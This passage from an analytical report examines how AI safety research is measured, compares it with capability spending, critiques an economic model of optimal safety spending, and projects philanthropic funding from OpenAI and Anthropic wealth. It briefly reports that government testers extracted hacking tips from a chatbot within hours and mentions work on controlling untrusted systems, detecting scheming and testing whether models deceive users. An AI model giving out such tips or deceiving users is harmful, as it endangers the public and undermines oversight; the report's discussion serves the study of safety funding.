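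| Stanford HAI | Six conferences | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | 329 to 1,521 papers, 2019 to 2025 | About 8%, flat |
| Silva | Ten conferences | Risks from highly capable AI systems | 34 to 1,282 papers, 2020 to 2025 | 0.5% to 6.4% |

*AI safety*, by Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), is the earliest of these. They wrote search queries for eleven topics, adjusted them in the database Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant, and then ran the same queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar. Explainability, or work on making a model's decisions understandable to people, contributed most of the growth, and AI policy had hardly any papers before 2018. Much of what they found was far from today's concerns. The journal with the most papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and decision trees and fuzzy systems, two older techniques, were among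 the most common keywords. Juric and colleagues also observed that much interesting work appeared only as preprints or blog posts, which made researchers more likely to reinvent one another's ideas.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, replaced keyword queries with a trained classifier. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, that together predicted those labels. They used the rules to label a larger set, trained the classifier on that set, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in their database. ETO describes its definition as broad by design, covering any research on making AI systems work as intended with few side effects. A paper on making an image classifier work on blurry photographs would probably qualify.

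ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, and the next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reports about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Safety's share of AI research stayed at about 2% because AI research overall was also growing quickly. The newest data, for 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 safety articles with American authors, which ETO gives as 21% of the total, implying about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles and a safety share of nearly 3%. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, so the small rise from 2% may not be real.

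Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) searched for keywords related to "responsible AI", a wider category that includes privacy and fairness. Security and safety was the largest part of that category, with 641 papers in 2025, up 23% in a year. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how far safety research deals with harm to Black people, uses the narrowest definition. It counts only papers about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, which is close to what the philanthropic funders in the previous section pay for. One language model screened the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers. A second then reread the 3,172 possible safety papers and kept the 2,182 for which safety was a main goal.

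The two conference counts show opposite trends from 2024 to 2025. Silva found that safety's share of papers rose from 4.0% to 6.4%. Dividing Stanford HAI's security and safety papers by Silva's totals for the same six conferences gives a fall from 4.4% to 4.0%. Interpretability explains some of the difference, since it makes up a third of Silva's safety papers and Stanford HAI probably counts much of it under transparency. But Stanford HAI's transparency papers grew by only 14%, while the conferences grew by 36%. The likelier explanation is that fixed keywords miss new vocabulary. They are also unreliable for words like "alignment", which can refer to human values or to lining up two images.

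Silva's method handles this problem better and held up fairly well when checked. A model from a different company matched 98% of the first-stage decisions about which papers to keep and 85% of the second-stage decisions about whether safety was a main goal. Errors of that size are too small to explain the rise since 2023, from 160 papers to 1,282.

Silva's total also supports the critics of McAleese's headcount. The ten conferences accepted more than two safety papers in 2025 for every technical FTE on McAleese's list, and machine learning papers usually have several authors. Many of those authors are probably academics and students who work on safety part of the time. Some are in China, which had 812 responsible AI papers in 2025, compared with 394 for the United States, according to Stanford HAI. McAleese's technical list includes one Chinese research group, with 10 FTEs.

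### How does this compare with capability research?

Nobody publishes a count of capability researchers, so the nearest substitute is the total staff of frontier developers. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. By May 2026 Anthropic had around 3,000 employees, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart in *Anthropic*. That is almost three times as many people as McAleese found in the entire safety field. Anthropic's staff grew tenfold in about two and a half years, while technical safety staff roughly doubled in three years.

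These totals include salespeople, lawyers and the safety teams themselves. Anthropic is also an extreme case because it was so small in 2023. Even if only a fifth of its employees work on capabilities (an arbitrary share), that is 600 people, as many as all the technical safety researchers on McAleese's list.

The number of AI safety papers is growing faster than the number of AI papers overall. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, only 6.3% more than the year before. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which used a language model to group AI papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic, also found the steepest growth in safety and robustness. Research on large language models, however, seems to have grown faster than safety research. ETO finds that it grew 886% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 312%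 for safety in a slightly earlier period, although some of the language-model articles are themselves about safety and many others only apply existing models.

Safety papers made up a growing share of the papers at Silva's ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, but the gap in absolute numbers also widened. The yearly number of safety papers rose by about 1,250, while the number of other papers rose by about 12,000.

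The two kinds of research also overlap. Alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour towards what people want, makes up 18% of Silva's safety papers. The same techniques make chatbots more useful and easier to sell, so a developer might reasonably put them in its product budget.

### Why neither people nor papers measure progress

An FTE can be a new trainee or a senior researcher with a large computing budget, and the two may differ enormously in what they achieve. Paper counts leave out unpublished research. Juric and colleagues noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety nonprofits, had decided by 2020 not to publish most of its work. The UK institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

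Paper counts also favour topics that suit conferences. In Silva's data, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) are mainly about controlling untrusted AI systems, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities or reducing biological risks. A lot of work on these topics appears in company reports and on websites, so the low share reflects what conferences publish more than neglect of the topics. The average safety article in ETO's data has 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. This shows that other researchers notice the work, but citations don't measure whether it makes any AI system safer.

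More papers can even slow a field down if good results become harder to find among weak ones. *Reproducibility* (2025) warns that AI publishing is approaching this point, and that companies could exploit the confusion when regulators ask for evidence. AI systems that do research make both headcount and paper counts less informative. A researcher who directs a dozen AI agents still counts as one FTE, so output can rise without any change in staff. A paper that once took months may take days, so the number of papers can grow quickly even if understanding does not improve.

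A more direct measure, at least for misuse, is how long skilled testers need to break a new model's safeguards. In spring 2026 the UK institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The New York Times reported that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

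## How much spending would be enough, and why might too little be supplied?

Economic theory gives good reasons to expect AI companies to spend too little on preventing disasters, though not too little on every kind of safety. It is less useful for deciding how much would be enough. The best-known estimate, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, implies that the United States should spend trillions of dollars a year, but it seems to contain a units error. With the units corrected, the model's estimates range from zero to about 16% of GDP, depending mainly on the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it.

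### Why developers may spend too little

Free riding discourages developers from paying for safety methods that they will publish. They may also spend too little on methods that they could keep to themselves, because research costs are mostly fixed and upfront. Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop and prevents $1 of accident costs per customer. A single company with 20 million customers would develop it to save $20 million. If four companies shared those customers equally, each would save only $5 million, so none would develop it.

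A developer's incentive to prevent an accident also depends on who would be hurt. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, distinguishes accidents that harm a product's users from those that harm outsiders. Customers avoid unreliable products, so a chatbot that invents facts loses sales, and the first company to fix the problem would gain a large advantage. But if a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a typical market failure.

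Lawsuits could make developers pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what they own. Trout considers a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover. He finds that the largest companies could pay it, though many startups might not, and concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. That conclusion doesn't extend to the worst disasters. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so 2,000 deaths would come to $20 billion and a million deaths to $10 trillion.

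Trout therefore expects companies to do plenty of incremental safety research and too little exploratory research. Incremental research improves techniques companies already use in their products. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers have refined this technique extensively. Exploratory research looks for new approaches, such as AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees. It may take years or fail, and rivals will share any benefit. He also sees plenty of room for basic research in younger fields such as interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and methods for controlling untrustworthy AI systems.

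The direct evidence for this shortfall is thin. Trout cites press reports of companies that rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" priority when the question's examples of safety research included work on biased decisions, a frequent but smaller harm. That suggests they worried most about rare disasters, but the survey doesn't measure what companies spend. Trout's employer might benefit from the compulsory insurance he recommends, though it did not fund the paper.

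Even when customers do reward safety, AI developers may invest too little in it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The developer's safety training benefits every firm, while each firm's own training benefits only that firm. Because the developer bargains with each firm over the access fee, it receives only part of the value of its safety work and may underinvest. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, since lower accident costs help each of them take business from the others. The model covers errors such as bad legal advice but not catastrophes.

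### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much people would give up, purely out of self-interest, to lower their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. He values a life at $10 million, as the US agencies do, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death.

In the model, people receive income *y*, spend *x* of it on reducing the risk, and consume the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. The catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a period of *T* years. People choose *x* to maximise

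*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction they get from consumption now, δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. The best level of spending satisfies

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) β*V*

The left side is the satisfaction people lose by consuming slightly less, and the right side is what they gain from the slightly lower risk. If the left side is larger even when spending is zero, they should spend nothing.

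Jones then needs a formula for the risk. If *s* is the share of GDP that people spend on reducing it each year, his formula is equivalent to

δ = δ₀ [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(*Ts*)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Probability of extinction with no spending | 1% |
| φ | Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 0.5 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would remove | 0.5 |
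| *T* | Years until the catastrophe happens or doesn't | 10 |
| *V* | Value of a remaining life | $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption |
| β | Discount on the future | 1% a year |

Jones adjusts the value of life for the ten-year wait. A typical 40-year-old has 40 years left now but only 30 when the risk arrives, which lowers the 180 years of consumption to 135. Discounting lowers it further, to about 122. He also assumes that the value of an extra dollar rises with the inverse square of consumption, so people find each further cut more painful. With all the baseline values, the condition for the best spending becomes

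2^(10*s*) = 4.23 (1 − *s*)²

(The 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122, where 6.93 is −*T* ln(1 − ξ), 0.5 is φ and 0.01 is δ₀.) The two sides are equal when *s* is 15.8%. Spending that share of GDP every year for ten years would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

Halving the initial risk lowers the best level of spending to 8.3% of GDP, and doubling the risk raises it to 23.2%. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, the best share is 7.2%. If it would remove 80%, the best share is 12.5%, which is also below the baseline because less money is enough to remove most of that risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, and the best share averaged 8.1%. In a third of the simulations, the best share was zero because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

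### A problem with the units

These shares are too high under Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth 122 years of consumption, which equals GDP in the model, that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of GDP. People would be paying about four times what the protection is worth to them. The likely cause is that the formula measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of reduced consumption as one.

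Counting all ten years divides the 4.23 by ten. At zero spending, the right side of the condition is then 0.42 and the left side is 1, so the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero. For a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so spending 15.8% of GDP is best for a 10% risk rather than a 1% risk. The table gives corrected shares of GDP for different values of the risk and ξ, with Jones's other assumptions unchanged.

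| Risk of extinction with no spending | A year's GDP removes 20% of removable risk | Removes 50% | Removes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% |

One can still argue for very large spending, but the argument requires a risk above 1% or some concern for people not yet born. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If all that risk fell within the next ten years, the middle column would apply and the best spending would be 8% to 16% of GDP. In another of Jones's cases, people also value one future generation as large as today's population. The corrected share for a 1% risk is then about 5%, compared with 29.5% in his paper.

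Jones continued to use the uncorrected results. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". According to the article, his modelling supports spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

### Safety money and AI money

Philanthropic funders expect to give at most about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, which is 0.006% of US GDP. One percent of GDP would be about 170 times as much.

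Investment in AI is already on that larger scale. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $515 billion of that in the first three quarters. Comparing such figures with safety funding can produce very different ratios.

| Money for AI | Money for safety | Ratio |
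|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital investment, 2026: $730 billion | Main philanthropic funders, 2023: $80 million | 9,100 to 1 |
| Same | Philanthropy recorded or specifically described, 2026: $840 million | 870 to 1 |
| Same | Philanthropy expected, 2026: $1.85 billion | 390 to 1 |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2024: $5 billion | Philanthropy, 2024: $110–130 million | about 40 to 1 |

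A ratio close to "one to ten thousand" comes from comparing investment in 2026 with grants in 2023, before most of the safety money arrived. The OpenAI figure, an estimate that Trout cites, comes closer to comparing research with research, but it covers only one developer. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* puts the ratio between 200 to one and 1,200 to one, and adds that it depends on how you count.

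The $730 billion also covers more than AI development, including Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud computing, and data centres used to answer customers' questions. Adding the developers' own commitments could count some spending twice, because developers rent computing from the same four companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, but some of that money may pay for data centres already included in the four companies' investment.

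The safety side of the ratio leaves out in-house research, for which companies publish no budgets. If 1% of the $730 billion paid for computing used by safety teams, that would add $7.3 billion, about four times the total philanthropists expect to give, and the ratio would fall from 390 to 1 to about 80 to 1. The 1% is arbitrary, but the example shows how much the ratio depends on in-house spending.

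Even an accurate ratio of safety spending to AI development spending would not show whether safety funding is too low. A bridge inspection can be adequate even though it costs far less than building the bridge.

### Would more money be worth it?

A better test is what another $1 billion a year would achieve. The United States has about 340 million people, whose lives are together worth $3.4 quadrillion if each is valued at $10 million. Spending $1 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 3.4 million. Under Jones's baseline values, the first billion would lower it by only about 1 in 9 million, which is why optimal spending in the corrected model is zero.

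Nobody has measured how effective AI safety spending is. In his simulations, Jones let the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate vary from 0 to 99%. A field that spends less than $2 billion a year may have unusually good opportunities, and it would only need to do about three times better than his baseline for another billion to be worthwhile. Another billion is therefore much easier to justify than spending 10% of GDP.

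Spending might also do harm, although Jones's formula assumes it can only lower the risk. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post whose title claims a shortfall of more than a thousandfold, asked how much each dollar reduces risk. The commenter added that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. This objection weakens the case for raising every safety budget at once, but it is also a reason to fund research into which projects work.

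Estimates of the risk are disputed. The economist Danial Lashkari's conference response to Jones, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, listed possible biases in the researchers' survey answers, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. It quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who thought that many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Jones told Gilson that even a 1% risk justifies economically large action. The corrected model doesn't support that claim for self-interested people at his baseline effectiveness, so the disagreement over the surveys matters more than he suggests.

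Another dispute is about how much people would actually pay to prevent extinction. In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) examined US government spending on stopping asteroids. She estimated that about $3 billion of spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. This is equivalent to saving about 4,000 lives at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value she takes from Jones. At $0.75 million per life, the corrected model recommends spending nothing in every case in the table above.

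But low spending on asteroids may not reflect what people want. Chevalier cites a survey in which only 9% of Americans said NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and suggests voters may find small probabilities hard to judge. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should be guided by standard cost-benefit analysis. They say this supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to future generations.

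Chevalier also points out that Jones doesn't specify who would pay, and that countries may free ride on one another's research. Europe, for example, spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. She expects the problem to be worse for AI, because a country that holds back its own AI industry also gives up income that others can take.

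The problem may not be a lack of money, either. In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically, which he thinks won't happen because AI is too valuable. Jones's comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic also suggests that money may not be what is missing. He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic, when the disease killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Most of that was economic activity people gave up to avoid infection, not money for research.

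If slowing AI development works best, most of the "spending" in Jones's model would be income from AI that people give up, so comparing it with grant budgets would be misleading. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would also make AI development more expensive.

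## How much more money is coming, and can the field use it well?

On the latest valuations, the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and employees, and a new fund at Anthropic own between $415 billion and $470 billion in shares that are held for charity or that they say they will give away. They have promised almost none of it to AI safety research. But if they gave the field even 2% a year, that would be more than $8 billion, over four times the most that philanthropists expect to give in 2026. The field probably could not spend that much well for several years, mainly because it has too few experienced people.

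### The $370 billion estimate

Most discussion of this money starts from *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay published on 19 May 2026 by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. She added up three pools of wealth. The first was the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $220 billion when the company was valued at $850 billion. The second was about $90 billion from Anthropic's seven founders, assuming that they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion and would give away 80% of their stake, as they had pledged. The third was $60 billion from Anthropic's employees. She raised this figure from an outside estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, made when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that estimate in proportion to Anthropic's value would have given $51 billion to $103 billion.

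The three pools add up to $370 billion. If the holders spent 10% a year, charities would receive $37 billion, adding about 6% to the roughly $600 billion Americans already give annually. Her upper figure, $100 billion a year, requires both companies to double in value and the donors to spend 15%.

She chose 10% because, on average, foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets each year and donor-advised funds pay out 20% to 25%. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets tax relief when they put money in and recommends grants from it later.

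### After Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the founders' pledge at $112 billion at that price. Dario Amodei had described the pledge in an essay in January, and in October Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued it at $79.4 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, which was 10% of the company before the listing rather than the 13% Ransohoff assumed. Their pledge is therefore worth only a quarter more than Ransohoff's figure, although the company's value rose by two thirds.

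The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund did not exist when Ransohoff wrote. Anthropic announced it in October and gave it 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total, worth $70 billion at the listing price. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. If the baseline is $83 a share, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at about $124.50.

About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares through a company programme. Anthropic matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one and pledges from newer employees one to one. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would draw $53 billion in matching gifts. At $83 a share, the pledges and matching gifts together would be worth about $66 billion.

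| Pool, in billions of dollars | Ransohoff, May 2026 | At Anthropic's listing price, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 167 to 220 |
| Anthropic's founders | 90 | 112 |
| Anthropic's employees, with matching gifts | 60 | 66 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | – | 70 |
| Sum | 370 | 415 to 468 |

The range for the OpenAI Foundation comes from valuations on different dates. According to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation held $167 billion on 31 December 2025: $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Ransohoff's $220 billion uses a May 2026 valuation and leaves out the rights. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) still gave about $130 billion in October 2026. That implies OpenAI as a whole was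 worth $500 billion, well below the May valuation Ransohoff used, so the figure was probably out of date.

The Anthropic figures are based on a market price, but they change a lot. Each $1 change in the share price changes the combined value of the three Anthropic pools by about $3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later.

Little of this money is available yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that most holders must keep their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, and that many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait up to 365 days, though they can release part of their holdings at about the same time as the employees. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable.

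### How much of it will donors spend each year?

Ransohoff's 10% may be far too high. A participant in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that wealthy Americans gave away only 1% to 1.5% a year in earlier waves of new wealth, despite public campaigns to make them give more. That rate covers what rich people give from their own money, whereas Ransohoff's applies to money already in a charity or pledged to one. But the founders still own their stakes, and Anthropic's filing calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, was also reluctant to rely on the estimate, given the record of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth.

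The OpenAI Foundation is a better test, because its shares already belong to a charity. It gave about $41 million in 2025. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). That is $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9% of its assets at the end of 2025. Ten percent of those assets would be almost $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so the US law requiring private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year does not apply to it.

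There are reasons to expect people at Anthropic to give quickly. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that a sense of "extreme peril" should make donors with AI wealth act sooner, even though few technology executives have managed to give most of their money away. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has little reason to set up a foundation that lasts a century. But donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, so an employee can collect the matching gift and the tax relief in 2027 and choose a charity much later.

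### How little is promised to safety

According to Olson, Anthropic says that its AI safety and interpretability research will stay inside the company and that the Public Benefit Fund is for other kinds of giving. The only possible use it has named is addressing AI's effect on the labour market, perhaps through payments to affected groups. In October EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money.

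The gifts that Anthropic has already announced are also mostly for causes other than AI safety. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that places young people in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. The closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which Canelakes classes as policy spending rather than charity.

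The founders have not said where their money will go. In his January essay, Amodei presented the pledge as an answer to the concentration of wealth, which suggests the money could go to poverty or inequality at least as much as to safety. Pollard's interviews with hopeful recipients were mostly about global health, cash transfers and animal welfare.

AI resilience is one of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial programmes. Its grants total more than $130 million, roughly an eighth of the $1 billion the Foundation has approved, but only part of the $130 million is for technical AI safety. The Foundation has also committed more than $125 million to scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

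### A model of what reaches the field

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates how much of this wealth could reach AI safety, strictly defined, and how much the field could use. The model starts with the owners' assets, then narrows them to the part they can sell, the share they pay out each year and the share they choose to spend on safety. It compares the result, the funding target, with the amount the field could spend responsibly. The base case gives these figures, in billions of dollars.

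| Year | Funding target | Usable spending or capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.22 (actual, as the model counts it) | – |
| 2027 | 0.41 | – |
| 2028 | 6.84 | 0.92 |
| 2033 | about 6.84 | first covers the whole target |
| 2035 | about 6.84 | 14.86 |

Almost all the growth comes in 2028, because the model assumes that both Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation can turn shares into cash that year. The field could use only 13% of the 2028 target. Unused money would total about $20 billion from 2028 to 2032, and donors would have to hold it back, pay it out in stages or spend it on building capacity.

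Chuzeville presents this as a scenario and invites people to challenge the assumptions. The most important assumption is how much the donors would choose to spend on safety. In the base case, Anthropic's founders provide $3.68 billion a year from a pool of $78.3 billion, or 4.7%, while the OpenAI Foundation provides $3.17 billion from $221.5 billion, or 1.4%. If both paid out 10% of their assets a year, as in Ransohoff's estimate, the founders would give 47% of their donations to safety and the Foundation 14%. The founders have said nothing to support a share as high as 47%, although it isn't absurd for people who started a company because they worried about AI.

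A more cautious estimate is still large. Suppose the founders and the OpenAI Foundation each give 14% of their donations to safety, and the Foundation keeps giving $1.5 billion a year in total. At November's share price, the founders would then provide about $1.6 billion a year for safety and the Foundation about $0.2 billion. The total of $1.8 billion is roughly what all philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026.

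The listing, by contrast, raises the original model's estimates. Chuzeville's figure of $78.3 billion for the founders is close to the value of their pledge at the last private price. Changing only that figure, to $112 billion, raises the 2028 target to about $8.4 billion. Since the field could not absorb even the original target before 2033, all the extra money would join the backlog, which would reach about $28 billion by 2032. The main result also leaves out Anthropic's employees. If they gave to safety at the same rate as the founders, they would add about $3 billion a year, some of which could arrive in 2027.

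The capacity figures are harder to judge. The model's $0.22 billion for 2025 is less than half of the $480 million to $570 million that grant records and funders' estimates show for that year, presumably because it uses a stricter definition. For 2026, funders have already recorded or specifically described about $840 million, nearly the amount that Chuzeville thinks the field could use in 2028. If the field's capacity grew just as fast but from the larger base, it would reach $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion in 2028. That would still leave more than $4 billion of the target unused. (A grant is also not proof of capacity, since an organisation can accept money and spend it badly.)

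The model may be too optimistic about the years after 2028. In it, capacity grows by an average of 49% a year until 2035, but the number of people working on AI safety has grown by only 17% to 40% a year. If capacity grew by 25% a year from the same $0.92 billion, it would not catch up with the original target until 2037, and the backlog in 2032 would be about $27 billion. Spending can grow faster than staff if each person uses more computing, but not indefinitely.

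In the model, the field could still spend the backlog of unspent money by the second half of the 2030s. Whether that is soon enough depends on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive, and donors who expect them soonest would gain the least from waiting.

### Why the field can't simply spend more

Absorptive capacity is how much new money a field can spend in a year before the value of what it buys falls sharply. For philanthropy as a whole, Ransohoff thinks an extra $50 billion a year would be manageable, since American charities already handle $600 billion. But she doubts that the new donors would find enough projects they like. She estimates that $50 billion would pay for about six organisations the size of the Gates Foundation, or 5,000 the size of a typical small think tank.

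Some charities can prepare for more funding by stocking up on supplies. GiveDirectly, for example, sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, so a shortage of phones would limit its growth. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly has raised investment to stockpile phones. AI safety research, however, depends on people who take years to train.

The field has about 1,100 full-time workers, so the 2028 target would come to more than $6 million per worker. At McAleese's old estimate of $1.2 million a year for a safety researcher at Anthropic, including overheads, the target would pay for 5,700 people, five times as many as the field has now. The field would take about seven years to grow fivefold at 25% a year, or about five years at 40%.

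Higher pay can attract engineers from other jobs quickly. It does much less to produce researchers who can choose a good question and notice when a result is wrong, because newcomers usually learn these skills from experienced researchers. Suppose 200 researchers are able and willing to train others, each trains two people at a time, and training takes four years. The field then gains 100 experienced researchers a year, whatever its budget. Giving each mentor five trainees could produce more, but each trainee would get less attention and the mentors would do less research of their own.

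Managers may be even scarcer. Most of the field's technical organisations are tiny, so few people in the field have run a research group of a hundred. A small group that receives ten times its usual budget needs finance staff, security, line managers and somebody to decide which projects to stop.

Somebody also has to choose the recipients. Coefficient Giving's AI fund made 189 grants in 2025. At that year's average grant size, distributing $6.84 billion would take about 4,000 grants a year, and at the larger average so far in 2026 it would still take more than 2,000. Coefficient Giving's staff already describe grantmakers as the main bottleneck, and experienced grantmakers in this field could often be doing or leading research instead.

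Computing power is the easiest thing to buy. Safety groups need it to train and test large models, and they could spend a great deal on it without pushing up prices much, because the whole 2028 target is less than 1% of what the four largest cloud companies plan to invest in 2026. But computing power is only useful to people with a good experiment to run, and outside researchers also need access to the newest models, which the developers control.

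Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026 equals about 93 grants of the 2025 average size, so it moves a lot of money for relatively little of the grantmakers' time. Part of the grant is conditional on hiring, which protects the funder if Resolution can't find the people but also makes the $160 million figure a poor guide to how much Resolution will spend.

The condition doesn't specify where new hires must come from, and Resolution has recruited from the UK's AI Security Institute. When a researcher moves from the institute to Resolution, the hire counts toward Resolution's target but doesn't add a researcher to the field. The move may still be worthwhile if the researcher gets more computing power or freedom, or if the institute can train a replacement. It could also be a loss, because the institute, as a government body, has a formal role in testing new models that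 a private group can't simply take over. A condition that counted only people from outside the field would measure added capacity better, but it would be harder to meet.

### Ways to use the money

Donors who can already spend could give earlier. The model's funding target jumps in 2028, but the work that would prepare the field for it, such as training researchers and managers, has to happen before then. Adding the 2028 target to what existing funders give in 2026 would multiply the total by five to nine, depending on whether one uses the expected or the recorded figure for 2026. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the total that others give, a dollar given in 2026 would also be worth five to nine times as much as one given after the jump.

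Coefficient Giving seems to accept some of this reasoning. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot, partly because "we want to spend faster in response to these trends". But the newly wealthy can't sell most of their shares yet, so early giving depends on older donors, or on new ones who are willing to borrow. It is also a gamble on the share price, because organisations that expand in 2026 expecting Anthropic money would have to dismiss people if the shares collapsed, much as FTX's failure left its grantees short in 2022. Chuzeville points out that both sources of money depend on the same kind of event, a stock market sale, and that a fall in AI shares would hit them together.

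Prizes and other payments for results save grantmakers from predicting who will succeed. A donor offers, say, $50 million for a method that passes a defined test, and pays only if a team delivers. This could bring in academics and company engineers whom no safety funder has met. Prizes work best where success is easy to check. For example, one of the OpenAI Foundation's health grants will pay for blinded competitions in which AI models predict how the body absorbs a drug, and the organisers can compare the predictions with measurements. Testing whether a model would deceive its users in circumstances that nobody has thought of is much harder, and a badly written test would reward teams for passing it without solving the problem. Prizes also favour teams that can cover their own costs until the prize is awarded, unless the donor adds grants or pays for intermediate steps.

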